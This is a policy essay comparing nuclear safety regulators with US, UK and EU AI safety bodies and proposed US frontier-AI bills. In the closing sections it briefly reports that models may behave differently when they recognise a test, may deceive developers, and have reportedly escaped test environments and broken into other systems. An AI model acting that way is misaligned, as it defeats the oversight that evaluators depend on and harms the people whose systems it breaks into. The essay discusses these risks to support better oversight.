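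The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. According to the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI. Instead, it gave a general statement that Trump had set up the Force and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. Sacks had joined that council earlier in the year.

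The two reports don't match exactly, since one describes a planned transfer and the other an informal reporting line. But they come from different news organisations, and the first relies on officials who were still in government, so the White House has probably gained more control over CAISSI. Neither report shows that anyone has altered a test result.

On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would take over the office until the Senate decides on a permanent director. If the reported arrangement stays with the office, some of CAISSI's staff now answer to Clayton, who is in charge of keeping America ahead in AI.

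An informal reporting line is a problem even if everyone involved means well. When DOE refuses to give the Board a document, the Board can send the request and the refusal to Congress. CAISI may have no such record to send if a White House aide telephones one of its officials and asks them to hold back a report.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

CAISSI has fared poorly as a small unit inside a standards institute. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The agencies that write the classified tests must consult the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISSI, but not CAISSI itself. Some people argue that moving it closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information said that coordination with Commerce had gone badly and that CAISSI's leaders needed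 to be closer to where decisions on AI are made.

Energy Secretary James Watkins made much the same choice for his department's nuclear safety office in 1989. A tester who finds something alarming three days before a release needs a quick way to reach someone who can act.

But Watkins wanted to hear bad news, and his office worked alongside an outside Board that published its views. CAISSI has no such board. The move has so far brought it no announced increase in funding, and the one instruction that reporters have traced to the White House made it less visible. Closer ties would do more for safety if the White House also committed to letting CAISSI publish and to giving it a permanent director.

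### Promoters on every side

Moving CAISSI from Commerce to the White House would not separate it from promotion, because both promote American AI. When Commerce approved the sale of advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, it said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance" (Commerce Department). The White House's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race for super intelligence and says "We intend to win it." It advertises faster permits for data centres and the export of American AI, "from chips to models to standards".

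The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional role, also promotes AI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. He put Energy Secretary Chris Wright in charge of combining the national laboratories' data, computing power and expertise (ExecutiveGov, *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission*). Fifteen federal agencies take part, along with companies and universities.

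DOE would also be an obvious place to test AI models for nuclear dangers, since few people outside it know enough to recognise a useful answer about bomb design. Its weapons arm, the NNSA, has already run such tests with Anthropic. The laboratories that know most about the hazard thus belong to a department that has promised results from AI. The AEC's emergency cooling researchers were in a similar position.

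### The United Kingdom

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, the same month as the American one. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for growing the British technology sector. In January 2025 the government agreed to take forward all fifty recommendations of a plan to get more AI built and used in Britain. The plan recommended special zones where data centres would get planning permission and electricity sooner, but also continued support for the institute.

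The institute changed its name in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement he presented an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July he signed a similar agreement with OpenAI, which also covered possible investment in British data centres and sharing technical information with the institute. The department was therefore seeking investment and services from AI companies while its own staff were testing their models.

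The institute has almost as little formal power as CAISSI. Its founding document said it was not a regulator. It has no statute of its own, ministers can reorganise it when they like, and companies give it access voluntarily. Its main advantage is a budget roughly eight times CAISSI's, which has let it hire a large technical staff, many of them from the leading AI companies and universities. Their expertise gives companies a reason to keep working with it.

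It also publishes results, within limits. Its first results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colours, so readers couldn't tell whose model had done what. It later published named results for some models, several of them from joint tests with the Americans, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than thirty models. The early caution shows how voluntary access can limit disclosure, because a tester that needs the company's goodwill for the next model has to think about how the company will take the report on this one. No public evidence suggests that the department has suppressed a finding to please an investor, but if it did, outsiders would have no right to find out.

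### The European Union

The European AI Office is the only one of the three that can give orders. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it in January 2024 inside its directorate for digital technology. Some of its units enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and one specialises in the safety of the most capable models. Others support research and robotics, help start-ups get time on public supercomputers, and encourage European businesses to use AI. One director oversees all of these units, and one commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both enforcing the rules and making Europe more competitive in technology.

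Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties, and it can do so in stages:

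- *Ask.* It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- *Test.* If the answers aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
- *Order.* It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.
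- *Fine.* A developer that breaks the rules, or refuses access, can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is close to what the AEC could do to a private reactor. The one large difference is that a utility needed permission before starting a reactor, whereas a developer can release a model in Europe without permission and the Commission has to step in afterwards.

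Two outside checks make the arrangement somewhat stronger than the AEC's was. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice. But the court protects developers from harsh decisions and does little to correct lenient ones. The Commission must also keep companies' secrets by law. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but it has no general duty to publish its own test results.

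The Commission faces pressure to be lenient. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, by up to sixteen months, as part of a package meant to make things easier for European business. It did not propose delaying its new powers over general-purpose models. The delay had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies needed were late. But the Commission was also deciding how soon to regulate European AI companies that it wanted to grow, as the AEC's commissioners once had to do with the industry they promoted.

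### The six bodies compared

On the five supports, the AI Office is most like the AEC, with strong powers and promotion under the same leadership. CAISSI and the British institute are closer to the Board, but they lack its legal right to an answer. CAISSI is the weakest of the three AI bodies on every support except access.

| Body | Tie to promotion | Powers | Appointments | Budget | Access | Publication |
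|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, to 1975 | Promoted nuclear power itself | Binding on private reactors, not on its own plants | Senate-confirmed commissioners who also ran promotion | Regulation got 14% of civilian reactor spending in 1974 | Full, as licensor or owner | Withheld its 1965 accident estimates |
| NRC | None at first; must now weigh nuclear power's benefits | Binding licences and orders | Five Senate-confirmed members, protection from dismissal now doubtful | $626 million in 2004, mostly from fees | Legal right, with inspectors at each plant | Public hearings and decisions |
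| The Board | Outside DOE | Advice that DOE must answer; no quorum to issue it | Five Senate-confirmed seats, one filled | About $42 million in 2026 | Legal right, which DOE has resisted | Regular site reports paused in July 2026 |
| CAISSI | Inside Commerce, with reported White House control | None | Acting director with no fixed term | $10 million | Voluntary agreements | Reports on models reportedly paused |
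| UK AI Security Institute | Inside the technology department | None | Chosen within government, no protection in law | About eight times CAISSI's | Voluntary agreements | Publishes at its own discretion |
| EU AI Office | Promotes AI itself | Binding orders and fines since August 2026 | Commission officials | Part of the Commission's budget | Legal right since August 2026 | List of riskiest models; test results may stay private |

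## What does the nuclear record suggest for AI safety bodies, and where does it not apply?

Private AI developers and the government's own AI programs need different overseers. The NRC, which can refuse a licence, is the closer nuclear model for the companies. The Board is the closer model for AI work in the national laboratories, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces, because Congress has seldom let an outsider stop secret defence work. Reactor licensing would not transfer well, since developers release new models every few weeks and a reactor review takes more than a year. The lessons about who appoints the overseer and who must respond to it transfer much better.

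### Three bills for private developers

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals to regulate developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, which republishes press releases. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

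*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. The bills differ mainly over who does the testing and how much a developer must prove.

Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Department's testing unit, now CAISSI, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require people to keep meaningful control, which could in effect stop fully automated AI research. The sponsors promise civil penalties and say states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Commerce Secretary could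 issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months later.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a reactor licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations, not government staff, would do the assessments. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

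The FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, as described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days. A longer order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and extending it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

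| Bill | Where the regulator sits | Who tests | Who can block a model | Who picks and removes the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Commerce | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | The secretary does so for CAISSI today; sponsors have announced no change |
| MONITOR | Commerce | Private verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval | No Senate vote or fixed term reported |
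| FRONTIER (July text) | Commerce | Private verifiers that Commerce licenses | Commerce Secretary | The secretary appoints, with no fixed term |

All three are weakest in the last column. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text creates its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of the definitions. That line provides only that the secretary appoints the under secretary, and in American law an official who can appoint someone can normally dismiss them too. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write most of the rules the act depends on. In the June draft behind the bill, the secretary would likewise appoint the CAISI director (Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*).

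### What placing the regulator in Commerce would repeat

The Commerce Secretary would hear both the tester's objection to a model and the company's warning that a delay would help China. The AEC's commissioners were in much the same position when they decided on the Fermi reactor's permit in 1956.

But Commerce doesn't design AI models or run the laboratories that train the leading ones, so the AEC is in one respect too harsh a comparison. NISA, the lenient and inexpert regulator inside Japan's economy ministry before Fukushima, is a closer match. A regulator in Commerce could fail in the same way even if no one there builds or sells AI.

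Under the U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has done enough when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This makes the conflict between promotion and safety part of the definition of "safe enough". The NRC, by contrast, may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. Under FRONTIER, a large enough promised benefit could justify a very large risk, and much of the evidence about benefits would come from the developer. Congress would have to change the definition to fix this, because moving the regulator out of Commerce would leave it in place.

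A developer could challenge an order to suspend its model, but the July summary describes no way for anyone to challenge a secretary who receives a verifier's warning and does nothing. State attorneys general who opted in would see some of the referrals, which is a partial check. Congress could strengthen that check with little effort by borrowing the Board's main tool. The secretary would have to answer each referral in writing within a few days and send both the referral and the answer to Congress.

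A separate commission would be better placed to say no, but its advantage would be smaller than in 1974 because the president could probably dismiss its members after *Trump v. Slaughter*. It would still have its own budget, Senate-confirmed members, and no duty to promote AI. However, a new AI commission would have to recruit most of its staff while companies kept releasing models, whereas the NRC opened with almost 2,000 people who already knew how to license reactors.

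Starting an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department is therefore defensible if the law also sets a date for moving it out. The Atomic Energy Commission gave its regulators their own director in 1961, but making them independent took another fourteen years and a political crisis. Congress has shown little sign of planning such a move for AI. In 2024 senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would also have put an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce.

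A safety body's funding matters at least as much as its place in government. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million and proposed $100 million a year, with permission to pay key experts above the normal federal scale. Even with legal powers, an underfunded unit would have to rely on the companies or their verifiers for its conclusions, much as DOE relied on its contractors in the 1980s.

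### The proposal to test models at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a different plan in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Under the bill, DOE would run a secure testing program to give Congress evidence for future regulation. The program would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, says that DOE would have 90 days to set up the program, that a developer who broke the rules could owe $1 million a day, and that the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

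Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet safety criteria before going on sale. LegisLetter describes the condition as compliance with the rules for participating in the tests. These conditions differ because a developer could follow all the participation rules with a model that turned out to be dangerous.

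The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later its sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had broken into public websites and systems. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before a recess that would run past the November election. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

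DOE has the weapons expertise to test AI well, but it also leads the Genesis Mission, the government's AI science program. Hawley and Blumenthal's plan would put AI testing and AI promotion in the same agency, as Congress did with weapons safety and weapons production in 1975.

The sponsors seem to regard DOE as a temporary home. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The text before the U.S. Senate would require the plan to use what the tests revealed about matters such as self-replication and scheming. Gathering evidence before setting up a regulator is sensible, but DOE would be advising Congress on whether to give DOE's own role to another body. In the 1990s the Board was asked in effect the same question about itself,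 and it argued for keeping the existing arrangement.

MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, supports the bill and notes that even nationalisation could be among the options. If the government took over AI development, it would own the hazardous systems, as it owned the nuclear weapons plants. A licensing agency like the NRC would then be much less suitable.

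### A board for the government's own AI

The government already has AI work that a regulator of companies would not cover. DOE's laboratories are building AI tools for the Genesis Mission, and the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos. The July FRONTIER text explicitly excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion makes some sense because a private verifier shouldn't review intelligence operations, but someone outside the program should still review them.

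Congress could create a small board of cleared technical experts for defence and intelligence AI, on the pattern of the 1988 law. These clauses would address the ways in which that law has failed:

1. Scope. The board would cover any powerful AI system that an agency or its contractor trains, modifies or operates for secret work, and would consider risks to staff as well as the public. If the agency disputed the board's authority over a system, the board would keep its access until the dispute ended. DOE used narrow readings of the Safety Board's remit to limit its work in both 2018 and 2026.

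2. Access. Cleared board staff could see draft rules, test results and records of what a system had done, and could talk to any employee without permission. Only the head of the agency could refuse a request, in writing and within five working days, with a copy to Congress. Silence would count as refusal. NNSA never formally refused to discuss fire protection at the PULSE laboratory with the Safety Board, but simply didn't reply in time.

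3. Answers. The agency would have ten days to answer a recommendation, or 48 hours if the board called it urgent. The agency's head would have to sign the answer personally. In 2019 the head of the weapons program, and not the secretary, rejected the Safety Board's advice on tritium.

4. Consequences. An agency that missed a deadline could not give the system new users or new tasks until it replied, unless its head signed a waiver explaining why the work couldn't wait. When DOE misses the Safety Board's deadlines, it only has to write another report.

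5. Vacancies. Members would stay until their successors arrived, and a majority of the members in office would be enough for a decision. The Safety Board's rule on staying past the end of a term stopped helping once the Board had lost its quorum.

6. Publication. Every three months the board would publish the number of systems it had reviewed, the advice agencies had refused and the answers that were overdue. The full report would go to cleared members of Congress. An agency could ask for deletions within ten days, but only to protect classified facts. A review of sensitive information was enough to interrupt all of the Safety Board's regular site reports in 2026.

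The ten-day deadline would be too short for a new ventilation system, but it is reasonable for an AI system whose operators can change its permissions in an afternoon. Harder repairs could take longer, once the agency had said what it would do.

The fourth clause gives the board more influence than the Safety Board has, and agencies would probably resist it most. Like Senator Glenn's 1987 bill, it would make advice harder to ignore. The waiver leaves the final decision to the agency, which matters in a military emergency. It may also help the board in court, because Congress may have more freedom to protect the members of a purely advisory body.

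Advisory status alone doesn't protect an oversight board from the president. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which advises on counter-terrorism programs, lost its quorum in January 2025 after Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. Congress could appoint some members of an AI board itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that congressional appointees may investigate and report, though they can't enforce the law. But intelligence agencies, which are already reluctant to share secrets with Congress, would resist such a board more.

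The publication clause is the most likely to disappoint, because the public can't judge from a count of refused recommendations whether any of them mattered. For the most secret programs, oversight would have to rely mostly on the board's reports to Congress.

### The argument over nuclear models for AI

Some of the first calls to regulate AI like nuclear technology came from AI developers. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI also openly supported licensing powerful models that year, before American politics turned against the idea.

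Licensing is attractive mainly because the developer has to show that a model is safe, so the government doesn't first have to prove that it is dangerous. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff ended up having to prove that the reactor was unsafe, and it kept running. A coalition of advocacy groups made a related case to the Senate in a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition called for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits because companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

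The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model without a licence. Licensing would also favour a few large companies, and if everyone relied on the same few models, everyone would be exposed to the same flaws. The investor Marc Andreessen objected more broadly that year, arguing that excessive caution had ruined nuclear power.

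Andreessen's history is too simple, since utilities cancelled many reactors for reasons that had little to do with the NRC. The point about large companies is stronger. AI developers with big legal teams could benefit from slow licensing, as the owners of existing reactors have. A company can also support regulation while limiting what the regulator may do. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

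The United States may no longer be choosing whether to license AI. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration's "voluntary" measures and its June 2026 export order against Anthropic together amount to a licensing system in practice.

### Where the comparison is weakest

In 1974, much of the country's knowledge of reactors was in government laboratories, so Congress could divide the experts between two agencies. With AI, most of the experts and nearly all the evidence are inside a few companies. The lesson that a regulator needs its own researchers therefore matters more for AI, but Congress can't supply them by splitting an agency.

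Private verifiers could supply some of the missing skill. The FRONTIER text requires them to show their independence from the AI industry, and GAO would report on it every year. But a developer would still choose and pay its own verifier. INPO, the nuclear companies' own inspection body, avoided the worst of this problem partly because the NRC backed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors.

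New models arrive every few weeks, so no regulator could give each one an 18-month review. But a well-funded agency may be able to keep up if each test takes 30 days. If five developers each released a model every six weeks, there would be about 43 models a year, and three or four tests would be under way at any time.

The rule for a missed deadline matters more than the length of the test. The institute criticizes one proposed federal framework for letting a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline, which would make the requirement's strength depend on the tester's staffing. A fixed deadline is much safer if the developer has to wait until testing is finished, or if a senior official has to sign off on releasing the model untested.

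The NRC also licenses a plant once and then inspects it for decades, and this approach could transfer well to AI. A regulator could approve a developer's testing and security, keep inspectors at the company, and review individual models only when they had new capabilities. The main risk is that the regulator never hears about a change, as happened with the 737 MAX's software. Inspectors may also fail to recognise what they see, as at Davis-Besse, so specialists elsewhere would need to check the reports of evaluators inside AI companies.

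*Nobody has a settled measure of "safe enough" for AI.* Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves will fail, and combine the results into a yearly chance of core damage. No comparable calculation exists for the chance that an AI model will deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon. Test results are also harder to rely on, because a model, unlike a reactor part, may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish a test from real use.

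The nuclear record suggests that an AI safety body can begin work without numerical safety standards. The AEC began licensing reactors in the 1950s on what its advisers called competent judgment, and the NRC adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986. Independence matters more when officials rely on judgment, because pressure for approval is hard to detect in a decision that can't be checked against a number. Copying the precision of nuclear limits too early would be a mistake. The July FRONTIER text, for instance, lets the regulator raise the computing threshold for covered models but not lower it, even though better methods may let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

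An AI model can spread beyond its developer's control, whereas a reactor stays inside its containment building and the NRC can order it to shut down. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can recall one after thousands of people have downloaded it or a thief has copied it. Models have also escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, according to Jacobs. Checks therefore have to come before internal use as well as before release. The SAFE draft provides for both, which reactor law never had to do.

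Preventing the theft of AI models also needs separate attention. An AI regulator could put this work and model testing under separate directors of equal rank, as Congress did with nuclear material and reactor safety in 1974.

Rivalry with other states is closer to a similarity between the nuclear and AI cases. Fear of the Soviet Union led the AEC to hurry in the 1950s and the Senate to have doubts about a strong safety board in 1987. Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and many supporters of fast AI development are thinking of competition with China.

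Reactors and warheads were separate products, so the NRC could delay a power plant without delaying a weapon. But the same AI model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a foreign network, so a regulator that holds it back for safety may also hold back the armed forces. Congress could let the president exempt a particular system for a limited time, and require the president to give Congress written reasons. That would be better than asking the safety regulator to weigh national rivalry, because it would be clear which decisions were about safety.

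### The case for keeping testers close to promoters

The best argument for leaving the testers where they are is that companies already give CAISI access without any law requiring it. A company may mention a problem early if it regards the tester as a partner, but respond through lawyers if it expects a penalty. Closeness to the companies may also help with recruitment, since the best researchers usually want to work near the newest models. A tester inside a department that the president cares about may also get a warning to the top of government faster than a small agency that officials ignore.

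Naval Reactors is the best evidence that one organization can both promote a technology and oversee its safety. But CAISI's head has neither the long tenure nor the technical control of a Naval Reactors director, and a Commerce Secretary who approved a dangerous model might well have left office before it did any harm.

Access and talent depend mostly on being close to the companies, and a separate regulator could be close to them too. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside the companies by law, and Congress could let any agency pay experts more. Goodwill would still matter, because a company can comply with a request slowly and narrowly, as DOE has done with the Board.

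A tester that relies on its influence with a cabinet secretary does well under someone like Energy Secretary James Watkins. That influence is hard to replace when the secretary leaves, so the tester needs a legal right to an answer from later secretaries.
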